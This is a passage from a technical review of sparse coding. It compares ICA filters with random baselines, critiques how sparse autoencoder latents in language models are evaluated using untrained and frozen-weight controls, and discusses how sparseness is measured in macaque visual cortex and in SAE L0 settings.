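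They scored the codes in three ways. The first measure, multi-information, is the redundancy left among the outputs:

$$I(y)=\sum_i H(y_i)-H(y)$$

H is entropy, roughly the number of bits needed to specify a value. If the outputs are independent, specifying them one by one takes no more bits than specifying them together, and I is zero. The joint entropy H(y) is very hard to estimate, but with suitable scaling it is the same for every code, so it cancels in a comparison of two codes. Random whitening removed 4.07 bits of redundancy per output from the colour patches. ICA removed another 0.13 bits, which is 3.2 percent of ICA's total. On greyscale patches ICA's extra share was 2.4 percent, and larger patches did not increase its advantage much beyond 3 percent.

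The second measure, average log-loss, depends on how well a code predicts new images. If a code's outputs are assumed to be independent, the code implies a probability for every possible patch. A lower loss means that real patches get higher probabilities. On colour patches the loss was 1.95 bits per output for random filters and 1.78 for ICA. A much simpler model reached 1.67. In that model, the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its length as a vector, which is roughly its contrast. Rotations don't change lengths, so the shapes of the filters don't affect this model. It has two adjustable parameters, while ICA has more than ten thousand on the same patches.

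The simple model does better because the outputs of the ICA filters are not independent. Many of them are large together in a high-contrast patch. Differences in contrast between patches also produce long-tailed outputs, which the previous section described as a sign of sparse structure. Even the random filters had outputs with roughly a Laplace distribution, and those of the ICA filters were only somewhat more sharply peaked. A unit that is usually near zero and occasionally large may therefore have a filter with no meaningful shape.

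The third measure is the trade-off between bits and accuracy. Eichhorn and colleagues rounded every output to a fixed step size, counted the bits needed to store the result, rebuilt the patch and measured the squared error in its pixels. Principal components needed up to one bit less per output than the oriented filters for the same error. The patterns that ICA adds to rebuild a patch are not at right angles, so rounding errors in different outputs can reinforce one another. In a two-dimensional illustration with the same number of bits, tilting the axes raised the error from 0.42 to 0.99.

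These results apply to linear codes with as many outputs as pixels. Eichhorn and colleagues didn't test an overcomplete code with competing units, such as Olshausen and Field's. They also doubted that accurate pixels are what an animal needs from its visual system, and they expected orientation to matter more in nonlinear models. Their result is still a useful warning. ICA reliably finds oriented filters that look nothing like random ones, but they barely improve the quantity that ICA optimizes. Without the random baseline, researchers could easily have credited these filters with the other 97 percent.

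### How researchers score the readability of latents

A latent that makes sense to a reader is the sparse autoencoder (SAE) counterpart of a receptive field that looks like a simple cell's. Someone reads the passages that activate the latent most strongly, sees that they all concern legal contracts, for example, and concludes that the SAE has found a "legal contracts" feature. A typical SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers now use language models for most of this work.

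In auto-interpretability scoring, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second language model, given only the description, then predicts when the latent is active, and the latent's score measures how well it does. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the original version in 2023. In their version, the second model predicted an activation for every token, and the score was based on the correlation between the predicted and real values. Paulo and colleagues later proposed two tests that require less computation. In "detection", the second model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

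A high score means that a short description is enough to predict when the latent is active. It doesn't show that the description is interesting, or that the language model uses the latent's direction for anything. A latent that is active only on the word "vegetables" will get an excellent score.

### Readable latents in untrained networks

If readable latents reflect what a language model has learned, they should be scarce in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained Top-k SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the vector had dimensions,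 with 32 active at a time. The team compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the network;
- a model randomized in the same way except for its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input, and the matching weights at the output;
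- the model as it was at initialization, before any training;
- a control in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word had a different input vector each time it occurred.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing, and summarized the results as the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, and only the control was close to chance. The randomized networks were also much closer to the trained one than to the control on the usual measures of reconstruction. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues in a single-layer model.

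The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a much cruder SAE, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. It was clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but its latents got similar auto-interpretability scores.

The latents of the trained and random networks differed in a way that the average scores hid. For each latent, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy of that distribution. A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, this entropy rose from early to late layers. In the randomized models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one token or a few. The sampled latents from the largest model show what this looks like:

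| Network and layer | Where the latent is active in the printed examples | Machine-written description | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, layer 28 | The token "old", including inside "Bartholdy" | "Old" as an indication of age | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Fully randomized, layer 16 | The fragment "cou", as in "couple" | Polite expressions of gratitude | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Trained, layer 16 | Numbers, mostly in European street addresses | Numbers used as identifiers or reference values | 0.41 | 0.96 |
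| Trained, layer 28 | Part of the name "Procter & Gamble" | Fragments of words, such as prefixes and suffixes | 0.42 | 0.71 |

A few examples can't establish a trend, but they show how the score can mislead. The latent with the highest score is from a network that had learned nothing. The second description seems to be wrong but still scored 0.95, possibly because a judge who sees several marked passages can notice the same fragment recurring. The latent for Procter & Gamble has a recognizable meaning and probably scored poorly because its description was poor.

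Across all the latents they sampled from this model, Heap and colleagues found that only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still well explained. In the randomized networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description predicted its activations. An average over 100 latents does not show this difference, because it counts the street-address latent and the "old" latent as equally good.

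### A synthetic test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can generate data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data points that were each a weighted sum of about 20 directions, drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, to match the true numbers. Three of them limit the number of active latents less strictly than Top-k does. BatchTopK fixes the total over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries.

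They ran the test in two versions. In the first, every feature was equally common, and the Top-k SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any latent. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be true of real text. All four SAEs then explained about 71 percent of the variance. Top-k recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

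Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. But explaining 71 percent of the variance is arguably not good reconstruction. The data contained no noise, so the true features with the right weights would explain all of the variance, and the team's own SAEs reached 85 percent on a real language model. The test also packs thousands of features into 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features together produce interference about half as strong as a real feature. Among more than 3,000 inactive features, dozens will look active by chance to anyone who measures only how far the data point extends in each direction.

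A second synthetic benchmark, with correlated features, partly addresses the first objection. A BatchTopK SAE with 100 active latents and a Top-k SAE with 20 both explained about 89 percent of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.64 for Top-k. SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations nearly equally well yet differ considerably in how well they recover the true features. On real activations, researchers can measure only the reconstruction, and nobody knows how much variance the true features would explain.

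Top-k's success in the easier version shows that a sparse autoencoder can recover a heavily overcomplete dictionary, at least when the data really are sparse sums of equally common, independent features. Korznikov and colleagues think the hard limit on every input leaves training less room to find another solution. Similarly, Rehn and Sommer's hard penalty suited V1 better than a soft one.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

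Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues also did the opposite, training SAEs on real language models while holding part of the SAE at random values. If the usual measures detect learned features, these crippled SAEs should do much worse than normal ones. There were three kinds:

- With a *frozen decoder*, every latent adds a fixed random direction to the reconstruction, and only the encoder learns when to activate it.
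- With a *frozen encoder*, each latent responds to a fixed random direction in the activations, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The team trained the SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Besides reconstruction, they used three measures. For auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents of each SAE, then sorted 100 passages per latent by whether they activated it. Half did, so guessing would score 0.5. For probing, the team picked the single latent whose activity best separated, for example, positive from negative reviews, and tested how well a simple classifier could sort texts using that latent. For causal editing, they tried to change one fact about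 a subject without changing the others. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still state that Parisians speak French.

The summary figures look devastating. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, each of these figures is for whichever baseline did best on that measure. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active latents, are more mixed:

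| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder is close on single-latent probing but far behind on editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across models, layers and baselines, with three training runs each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

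Still, the baselines come uncomfortably close. A frozen encoder's latents respond to random directions, and one of them alone could sort texts with an accuracy of 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues put this down to the size of the dictionary. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any topic by accident, and the test picks the best one. A trained SAE benefits from the same selection, so its 0.72 should be compared with something like 0.64 or 0.69 and not with the 0.5 of pure guessing. (How probes on latents compare with simpler methods is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

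The editing results on the other two layers are less informative than they seem. The editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get full marks on the second part and none on the first, for a score of about 0.5. On Llama, a trained SAE scored 0.53 and its soft-frozen version 0.52. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet still scored 0.49 on editing. Probably neither the trained SAE nor its soft-frozen version could edit facts in that layer, so only layer 12 of Gemma provides a real comparison.

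### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results on both interpretability and editing, and it is also the least random of the three baselines. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to reach any real feature. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within that range of any of the 73,728 starting directions, and infer that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently.

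The calculation shows that no latent can line up closely with a feature, but a latent can still move a long way towards one. Suppose a decoder direction starts at right angles to a feature. It can turn until its cosine similarity is 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with the feature. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a soft-frozen decoder can learn a great deal about the features while technically staying near its starting point.

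Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. When they required a similarity of 0.95, a direction could gain at most about 0.31 in this way. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These results weaken the objection but don't remove it, because 0.31 is still about fifteen times the typical chance value. The frozen decoder is the cleaner test because its directions can't turn at all, and its editing score was 0.55.

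A simpler objection on interpretability is that a soft-frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn. An auto-interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so it is not very surprising that the latents are readable. The frozen encoder is the baseline that randomizes when latents are active, and its scores were much lower. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. On this evidence, auto-interpretability scores can be used to distinguish a trained encoder from a random one on a real language model but, according to Heap and colleagues, not to determine whether the language model itself has been trained.

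Korznikov and colleagues also ran the baselines for Top-k SAEs on Gemma, and the baselines again stayed competitive. The team takes this to mean that Top-k performs well on synthetic data only because the setup is simple. That doesn't seem to follow. If the measures can't distinguish learned features from random ones, similar scores leave open whether Top-k has found the features in Gemma.

None of this justifies reporting a high score by itself as proof that an SAE has found a model's features, which is the practice the paper criticizes. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, repeating the runs, and comparing the SAE with the baselines separately on each measure.

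### Structure in the text or structure in the model

Bricken and colleagues had already acknowledged that readable latents might reveal only patterns in the text, and not how the language model works. Heap and colleagues' result makes this possibility more plausible.

A network with random weights could produce readable latents because each token enters as a fixed vector, which the residual stream carries upwards while the layers add their own contributions. The vector for "vegetables" is therefore still partly present many layers later, whether or not those layers do anything useful. An SAE with more latents than there are tokens in the vocabulary can give each common token its own latent. The latent's description is then accurate and scores highly, although the structure came from the text and how it was split into tokens. The control supports this explanation, since scores fell to chance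 when the same token no longer had the same vector each time.

Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks may add sparse structure as well as preserve the structure already in their input. In small experiments, they passed artificial data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the outputs. The SAEs could reconstruct the outputs fairly sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure to preserve. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. So some of the sparsity that an SAE finds could be a side effect of the network's architecture. The team leaves open whether preserved or added structure explains the results in full-size models.

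However, language models learn by predicting text, so a good one should represent the regularities in that text, and it certainly has to distinguish one token from another. A single-token latent in a trained model may well correspond to something the model uses, even though an untrained model would have given a similar one. The random baseline shows that readability isn't enough to establish that the model uses a latent, but it doesn't show that readable latents are artifacts.

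Latents found only in trained networks are better evidence. Nothing about a random network would lead it to give similar vectors to the numbers in Austrian, Swiss and Italian street addresses, or to separate them from other numbers. If an SAE finds a latent like that in a trained network, and no comparable latent when the weights are random, then training must have organized the activations that way. Heap and colleagues call token entropy only a rough indicator of such "abstractness". It would also be high for a latent that responded to unrelated words, so it matters that the latent also has a good description.

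Board games offer another way to separate the two, because surface patterns in the data are less likely to coincide with the concepts that matter. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. They suggest that text is unusual because a rare word is often meaningful in itself, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. If that's right, the readability of features is particularly weak evidence of learning when the data is text.

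A latent that exists only because of training might still play no part in what the model does next. Testing this requires changing the latent and comparing the effect with a random baseline, since changing any direction in a network is likely to have some effect. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* reports such a test on a small network that forecasts how volatile the market expects an American share index fund to be. The standard checks identified five families of concepts in the SAE's latents, all stable across training runs. Only one family stood out when the effect of altering each latent was compared with that of altering random latents, with an effect 4.5 times its baseline. Other quantities, such as the current price, could be read from the SAE's code with a simple linear model, but altering their latents one at a time had no more effect than altering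 random ones.

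## Measuring how sparse the activity is

Receptive fields and readable latents are evidence about what each unit responds to. The sparse coding hypothesis is about how many units are active at once, which has to be measured separately. How sparse the activity appears depends on the index, the recording method and the stimuli. In a sparse autoencoder, the researcher largely sets the sparsity in advance.

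### Two indices

Neuroscientists often use the Treves-Rolls index, which compares the average response with the average squared response. If N units give responses r₁ to r_N to a stimulus, then

$$a=\frac{\big(\frac1N\sum_i r_i\big)^2}{\frac1N\sum_i r_i^2} \qquad\qquad S=\frac{1-a}{1-1/N}$$

a is a graded measure of the fraction of units that are active. When k of the N units respond equally and the rest are silent, a is exactly k/N. S reverses and rescales a, so S is 0 when all units respond equally and 1 when only one responds. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* applies S to responses to 118 natural images.

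If four units have responses (10, 0, 0, 0), the average is 2.5 and the average square is 25, so a is 6.25/25, or 0.25, and S is 1. The responses (4, 3, 2, 1) have the same average, but their average square is 7.5, which makes S about 0.22. Adding 1 to every response in the first case, as if each unit had a little background activity, gives (11, 1, 1, 1) and lowers S to about 0.81, although the stimulus has the same effect as before. Experimenters who subtract background firing will therefore report sparser codes than those who don't.

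Activity sparseness is a simpler measure, the fraction of units whose response stays below a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, it is 0.75 for (10, 0, 0, 0) and stays the same after adding 1 to every response, so a little background activity doesn't affect it. But it depends heavily on the threshold. For (4, 3, 2, 1), it is 0.5 with a threshold of 2.5 and 0.75 with a threshold of 3.5.

Values from different papers are often not comparable. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages*, for example, divides the variance of the responses by their squared mean. For a fixed number of units, this ranks responses in the same order as the Treves-Rolls index but on a different scale, with (10, 0, 0, 0) scoring 3 and (4, 3, 2, 1) scoring 0.2.

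### Why population and lifetime values can differ

Both indices work in two directions. Applied to many units and one stimulus, they measure population sparseness. Applied to one unit and many stimuli, they measure lifetime sparseness, with rᵢ now standing for the unit's response to stimulus i. Simple cases with four units and four stimuli show how far apart the Treves-Rolls values can be:

| Responses | Population index | Lifetime index |
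|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 responds equally to every stimulus, the others never respond | 1 for every stimulus | 0 for unit 1, undefined for the rest |
| All units respond equally to stimulus 1 and to nothing else | 0 for stimulus 1, undefined for the rest | 1 for every unit |
| Each unit responds to a different stimulus | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row matches what advocates of sparse coding mean. Real data are less extreme, and researchers dispute whether the two values agree in practice. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* describes conflicting results from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, where one group found the two values identical and another did not.

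With activity sparseness, the population and lifetime averages must be equal, provided that each neuron keeps the same threshold for every image. The responses can be laid out in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each image, with a tick wherever a response exceeds the threshold. The average fraction of ticks per column is the population value, and the average fraction per row is the lifetime value. Both equal the total number of ticks divided by the number of cells.

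### Imaging a thousand neurons in awake monkeys

For decades, experimenters mostly recorded one V1 neuron at a time and inferred population sparseness from lifetime sparseness. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, measured population sparseness directly in two awake macaques. They used a virus to make neurons produce GCaMP5, a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell, and tracked each cell's glow with a two-photon microscope. The monkeys fixated on a spot while 2,250 natural images appeared three times each, for one second at a time. The microscope covered a patch of cortex 0.85 millimetres on each side, with 1,225 usable neurons in one monkey and 982 in the other.

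Tang and colleagues counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's peak response across all the images. On average, an image strongly activated 6.0 of the 1,225 neurons (0.49 percent) in the first monkey and 4.1 of the 982 (0.42 percent) in the second. The average neuron responded strongly to 0.49 percent of the images in the first monkey and 0.41 percent in the second. They present this agreement as a finding about population and lifetime sparseness, but the percentages have to match because both are the number of strong responses divided by the number of neuron-image pairs. The small difference in the second monkey is due to rounding.

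The team then tested how much information the strong responses carry. A simple decoder compared the population's response on one trial with the average response to each image on the other two. It picked the right image out of 2,250 on 54 percent of trials for one monkey and 38 percent for the other, compared with 0.04 percent for guessing. When all but the strongest 0.5 percent of responses were set to zero, it was still right on 28 and 21 percent of trials. Removing only that 0.5 percent also cut accuracy by about half.

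A few strong responses carry a disproportionate share of the information, but the weaker ones matter too. The decoder needed the top 30 to 40 percent of responses to reach 99 percent of its full accuracy. "Super-sparse" fairly describes the strong responses in this patch of V1, but the result does not show that the other 99.5 percent of neurons were silent or that the next area could do without them.

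The half-peak rule also makes the result depend on how many images the experimenters show. Suppose a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, in which stronger responses are steadily rarer. With 100 images, about 9 percent of them will on average exceed half of the highest response. With 2,250 images, the figure for the same neuron falls to about 2 percent, because showing more images tends to produce a higher peak. The measured figure of 0.5 percent is even lower, which suggests that these neurons were more selective than one with exponentially distributed responses, although noise that inflated the measured peaks would have the same effect. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because for more than 96 percent of the neurons the strong responses were significantly more repeatable than in shuffled data.

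### A continuum in V1 and V4

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) found much less uniformity. The team analysed electrode recordings of 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway. The monkeys saw 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session. For each area, the team trained a neural network, called a digital twin, to predict every neuron's response to an image. They kept the neurons whose responses the twins predicted reasonably well (443 in V1 but only 205 in V4) and used the twins to estimate those neurons' responses to 1.2 million photographs.

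Karantzas and colleagues measured lifetime sparseness by skewness, which is large when a neuron responds weakly to most images and very strongly to a few. In both areas, neurons ranged continuously from highly selective to responding in a graded way to almost everything. The less sparse neurons tended to have higher background firing rates, and images could raise or lower their activity from that background. The same continuum appeared in three visual areas of the mouse. They conclude that neurons in visual cortex are distributed rather than strongly sparse, and they cite earlier reports that complex cells, a major class of V1 neurons, respond to a large fraction of natural images.

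These results depend on the digital twins. The skewness of the predicted responses correlated with that of the recorded responses at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. These correlations are strong enough to support a continuum across the population, but they leave any particular neuron's position on it rather uncertain.

The disagreement with Tang and colleagues is also smaller than the labels suggest, because the two teams could label the same responses differently. Karantzas and colleagues call a neuron non-sparse if its skewness is below 2, which is the skewness of an exponential distribution. A neuron with exponentially distributed responses would therefore be borderline by their measure. By the half-peak rule, the same neuron would count as very sparse, since it would respond strongly to only about 2 percent of 2,250 images, and to less than 0.1 percent of 1.2 million.

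Karantzas and colleagues suggest that the population code might be sparse even if individual neurons respond broadly, as long as different neurons are active for different images. This can be true by some indices of sparseness, but not if we count active neurons using fixed thresholds, because if every neuron is active for half of the images, the average image activates half of the neurons.

### What each method misses

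Electrodes detect neurons by their impulses, so they are likely to miss a cell that almost never fires. This makes activity in the cortex look less sparse than it is. Tang and colleagues add that neurons in the upper layers of V1 are small and densely packed, which makes it hard to cleanly isolate a single cell's signal for hours.

Calcium imaging has the opposite problem with weak responses. GCaMP5 tracks firing rates well between about 10 and 150 impulses a second but can miss responses below that range, so a neuron firing at a low rate may count as silent, which raises the Treves-Rolls index. Tang and colleagues chose the half-peak rule partly because it is less sensitive to such errors. A related protein, GCaMP6, saturates above 60 to 80 impulses a second, which flattens the strongest responses and makes the code look less sparse. Imaging can miss silent cells too. Many cells were too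 dim to see at rest, so the team located them by their responses to the images. This excluded any neuron that responded to none of the 2,250 images from the 1,225 neurons in the sample.

Sparseness also depends on how the animal looks at the images. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1 during active visual sensing*, recorded 217 units in macaque V1, first when an image appeared in front of a fixating monkey and then as the monkey moved its eyes freely around the image. Only 53 percent of the units responded detectably when the image appeared, but 86 percent did when the eyes landed somewhere new. Lifetime sparseness also rose during free viewing, meaning that units responded more selectively, but the rise was significant only in the upper layers of the cortex. Tang and colleagues imaged one of those layers with the eyes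 held still, so their number may not apply to the rest of V1 or to ordinary looking.

### How sparse is sparse enough?

Even a perfect measurement of sparseness would need a standard for comparison, and Zylberberg and colleagues point out that it is not obvious what absolute standard the cortex should meet. Relative changes are easier to interpret, such as when a larger image makes the same neurons respond more sparsely or when animals gain visual experience. Later sections cover both.

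The lack of a standard matters because ordinary neurons can score highly without any special mechanism. Suppose a neuron applies a filter of any shape to random noise, and the filter's output follows a bell curve centred on zero. Firing rates can't be negative, so the neuron stays silent when the output is below zero, which is enough to give a lifetime Treves-Rolls index of about 0.68. If the neuron fires only when the output is at least two standard deviations above average, it responds to only 2.3 percent of inputs and the index rises to about 0.99. These scores require only a preferred pattern and a threshold, which nearly all neurons have, and no optimization for efficient representation.

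Such a neuron's activity is sparse, so the calculation doesn't cast doubt on recordings of sparse activity. But a high index is weak evidence that the cortex selects a small set of neurons to explain each image, as Olshausen and Field's model does, because independent filters with high thresholds would score just as well.

### When the same neurons are always the active ones

The recordings may also show the wrong kind of sparseness. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, pointed out that population indices ignore which neurons are active. If the same few neurons fire strongly for every stimulus, as in the first row of the table above, the population looks perfectly sparse but its activity conveys nothing about the stimulus. They call this pseudosparseness and measure it by the average correlation between the population's responses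 to different stimuli. The correlation is 0 if each stimulus activates an unrelated set of neurons and 1 if every stimulus produces the same pattern.

They calculated the measure for 15 sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex and got values from 0.59 to 0.98. For 66 units in V1 of one monkey, the value was 0.78 for both gratings and natural images. The units' average responses to gratings and to natural images had a correlation of 0.987, so units that fired a lot for one kind of picture also fired a lot for the other.

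Lehky and colleagues looked for the cause with a simple simulation in which model neurons had overlapping preferences and different levels of background activity. Giving every neuron the same background activity reduced pseudosparseness from 0.74 to 0.33, and a more varied set of stimuli reduced it further. Much of the correlation in real recordings may therefore come from stable differences in background activity between neurons.

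This limits the objection. A later area could learn to discount a constant background and respond to what changes, and the changes might be sparse. The V1 recordings also came from anaesthetized monkeys, and some of the units were small clusters of neurons. But the objection does undermine any claim that rests only on the shape of the population's response. Tang and colleagues' decoding results are better evidence on this point than their 0.5 percent figure. A decoder could not identify half of 2,250 images if they all produced the same pattern. The 0.5 percent figure measures each neuron against its own peak, which hides that some neurons are always more active than others.

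Measured sparseness also depends on population size. Lehky and colleagues used kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, and subtracted 3 so that a bell curve scores 0. The 66 V1 units scored about 2.2 for gratings and 3.0 for natural images, while populations of ten from the same experiments scored around −0.7 and −0.6, because small samples cannot show long tails. By the same formula, a pattern with a single active unit scores about 60 in a population of 66, 4.3 in one of ten, and −1.25 in one of four.

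### L0 is a setting

The recording problems don't arise with an SAE, because a researcher can read out every latent exactly. But the researcher largely chooses L0, the average number of active latents, so a low value is not a finding about the language model.

L0 is not comparable with the cortical figures, because it counts every latent above zero, while Tang and colleagues counted only responses above half of a neuron's peak. An SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 200 has 0.6 percent of its latents active on an average token, but the closeness of this figure to the 0.5 percent in V1 is meaningless. Adding 32,768 latents that are never active would also halve the SAE's percentage without changing its L0.

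How well the SAE reconstructs the activations at a given L0 is more informative, but it also needs a reference value. If the activations were pure noise, equally strong in all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, keeping only the 160 largest coordinates of each vector would still explain about 35 percent of the variance, because the largest coordinates hold a disproportionate share of it. In the previous section, a trained SAE with about 160 active latents explained 85 percent on a layer of this model. The 50-point gap is evidence of structure in the activations, although not all of that structure has to be sparse.

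### Testing language models against control data

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt to measure sparsity against controls. Instead of an SAE, they used sparse coding, with a new search for the coefficients of each input. Counting the nonzero coefficients was unreliable because it overestimated the number of active features in artificial data. One of their better measures divides the sum of the coefficients by the largest coefficient. The coefficients (10, 0, 0, 0) give 1, and (4, 3, 2, 1) give 2.5, so weak coefficients count only in proportion to their size. Their preferred measure, the normalized loss, adds a penalty for reconstruction error.

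They first tried these measures on artificial data. When each data point was a sum of a few directions, both measures tracked the true number of directions up to about 20 and then levelled off. Both also separated such data from three kinds that were not sparse sums: data that followed a bell curve in every direction, a version of this with occasional very long vectors, and vectors whose coordinates were all plus or minus a fixed value. The plain count failed to single out the data with very long vectors.

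Deng and colleagues then tested small language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The token embeddings had a much lower normalized loss than Gaussian noise. Every layer of four BERT models also counted as sparse, and the first and last layers were generally the sparsest. The reconstructions in these four models explained at least 98 percent of the variance.

The artificial controls were well chosen, but the comparison for real models was weaker. For the embeddings, they plotted only a standard bell curve as a reference, which has equal variance in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and data concentrated in a few directions can be described with few coefficients even if they contain no separate features. Noise with the same correlations as the activations would have been a harder test. A network with random weights would also have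 been harder, especially since Heap and colleagues later found that an SAE can reconstruct such a network's activations fairly sparsely too.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the number of active latents, has a right value, and that other values produce latents that mix features. Researchers have often treated L0 as a matter of taste, accepting a larger error in exchange for fewer active latents.

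A small example shows why too low an L0 does this. Suppose feature A is present on every input and feature B on half of them, both with strength 1 and at right angles, and the SAE can use only one latent. If the latent points exactly along A, the squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. If the latent tilts to contain half as much B as A, the error is 0.2 on every input. Training therefore favours the tilted latent, which adds some B to the reconstruction even when B is absent. For features that seldom occur together, the latent instead contains a negative amount of the other feature.

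Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the same effect in artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, while with an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. When they limited an SAE with the correct directions to an L0 of 5, its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. Plotting error against L0, the usual way to compare SAE designs, would therefore have made the wrong dictionary look better.

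Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model, but it can be estimated from the similarity between decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so the average similarity should be lowest near the right L0, as it was in the artificial data. On one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 probing tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure their latents probably mix features more than necessary.

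The method is better at ruling out low values of L0 than at finding the right one. On the Gemma layer, the similarity stayed almost constant over a wide range above 200. On another Gemma layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so a single correct L0 may not exist. The agreement with probing is reassuring, but it is indirect evidence because a latent can be useful for sorting texts without matching one of the model's features.

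When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs, which learn their thresholds, on the artificial data, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. A similar plateau in a language model would be evidence that the data, rather than the researcher, had determined L0, which could then serve as a real measurement.

### Latents that are active much of the time

An average such as L0 can also hide large differences between latents. Some latents are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, and researchers have disagreed about whether these "dense" latents are faults in the SAE. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They found the directions that an SAE's dense latents covered, removed them from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data,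 new ones should have appeared, but very few did. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had many more dense latents.

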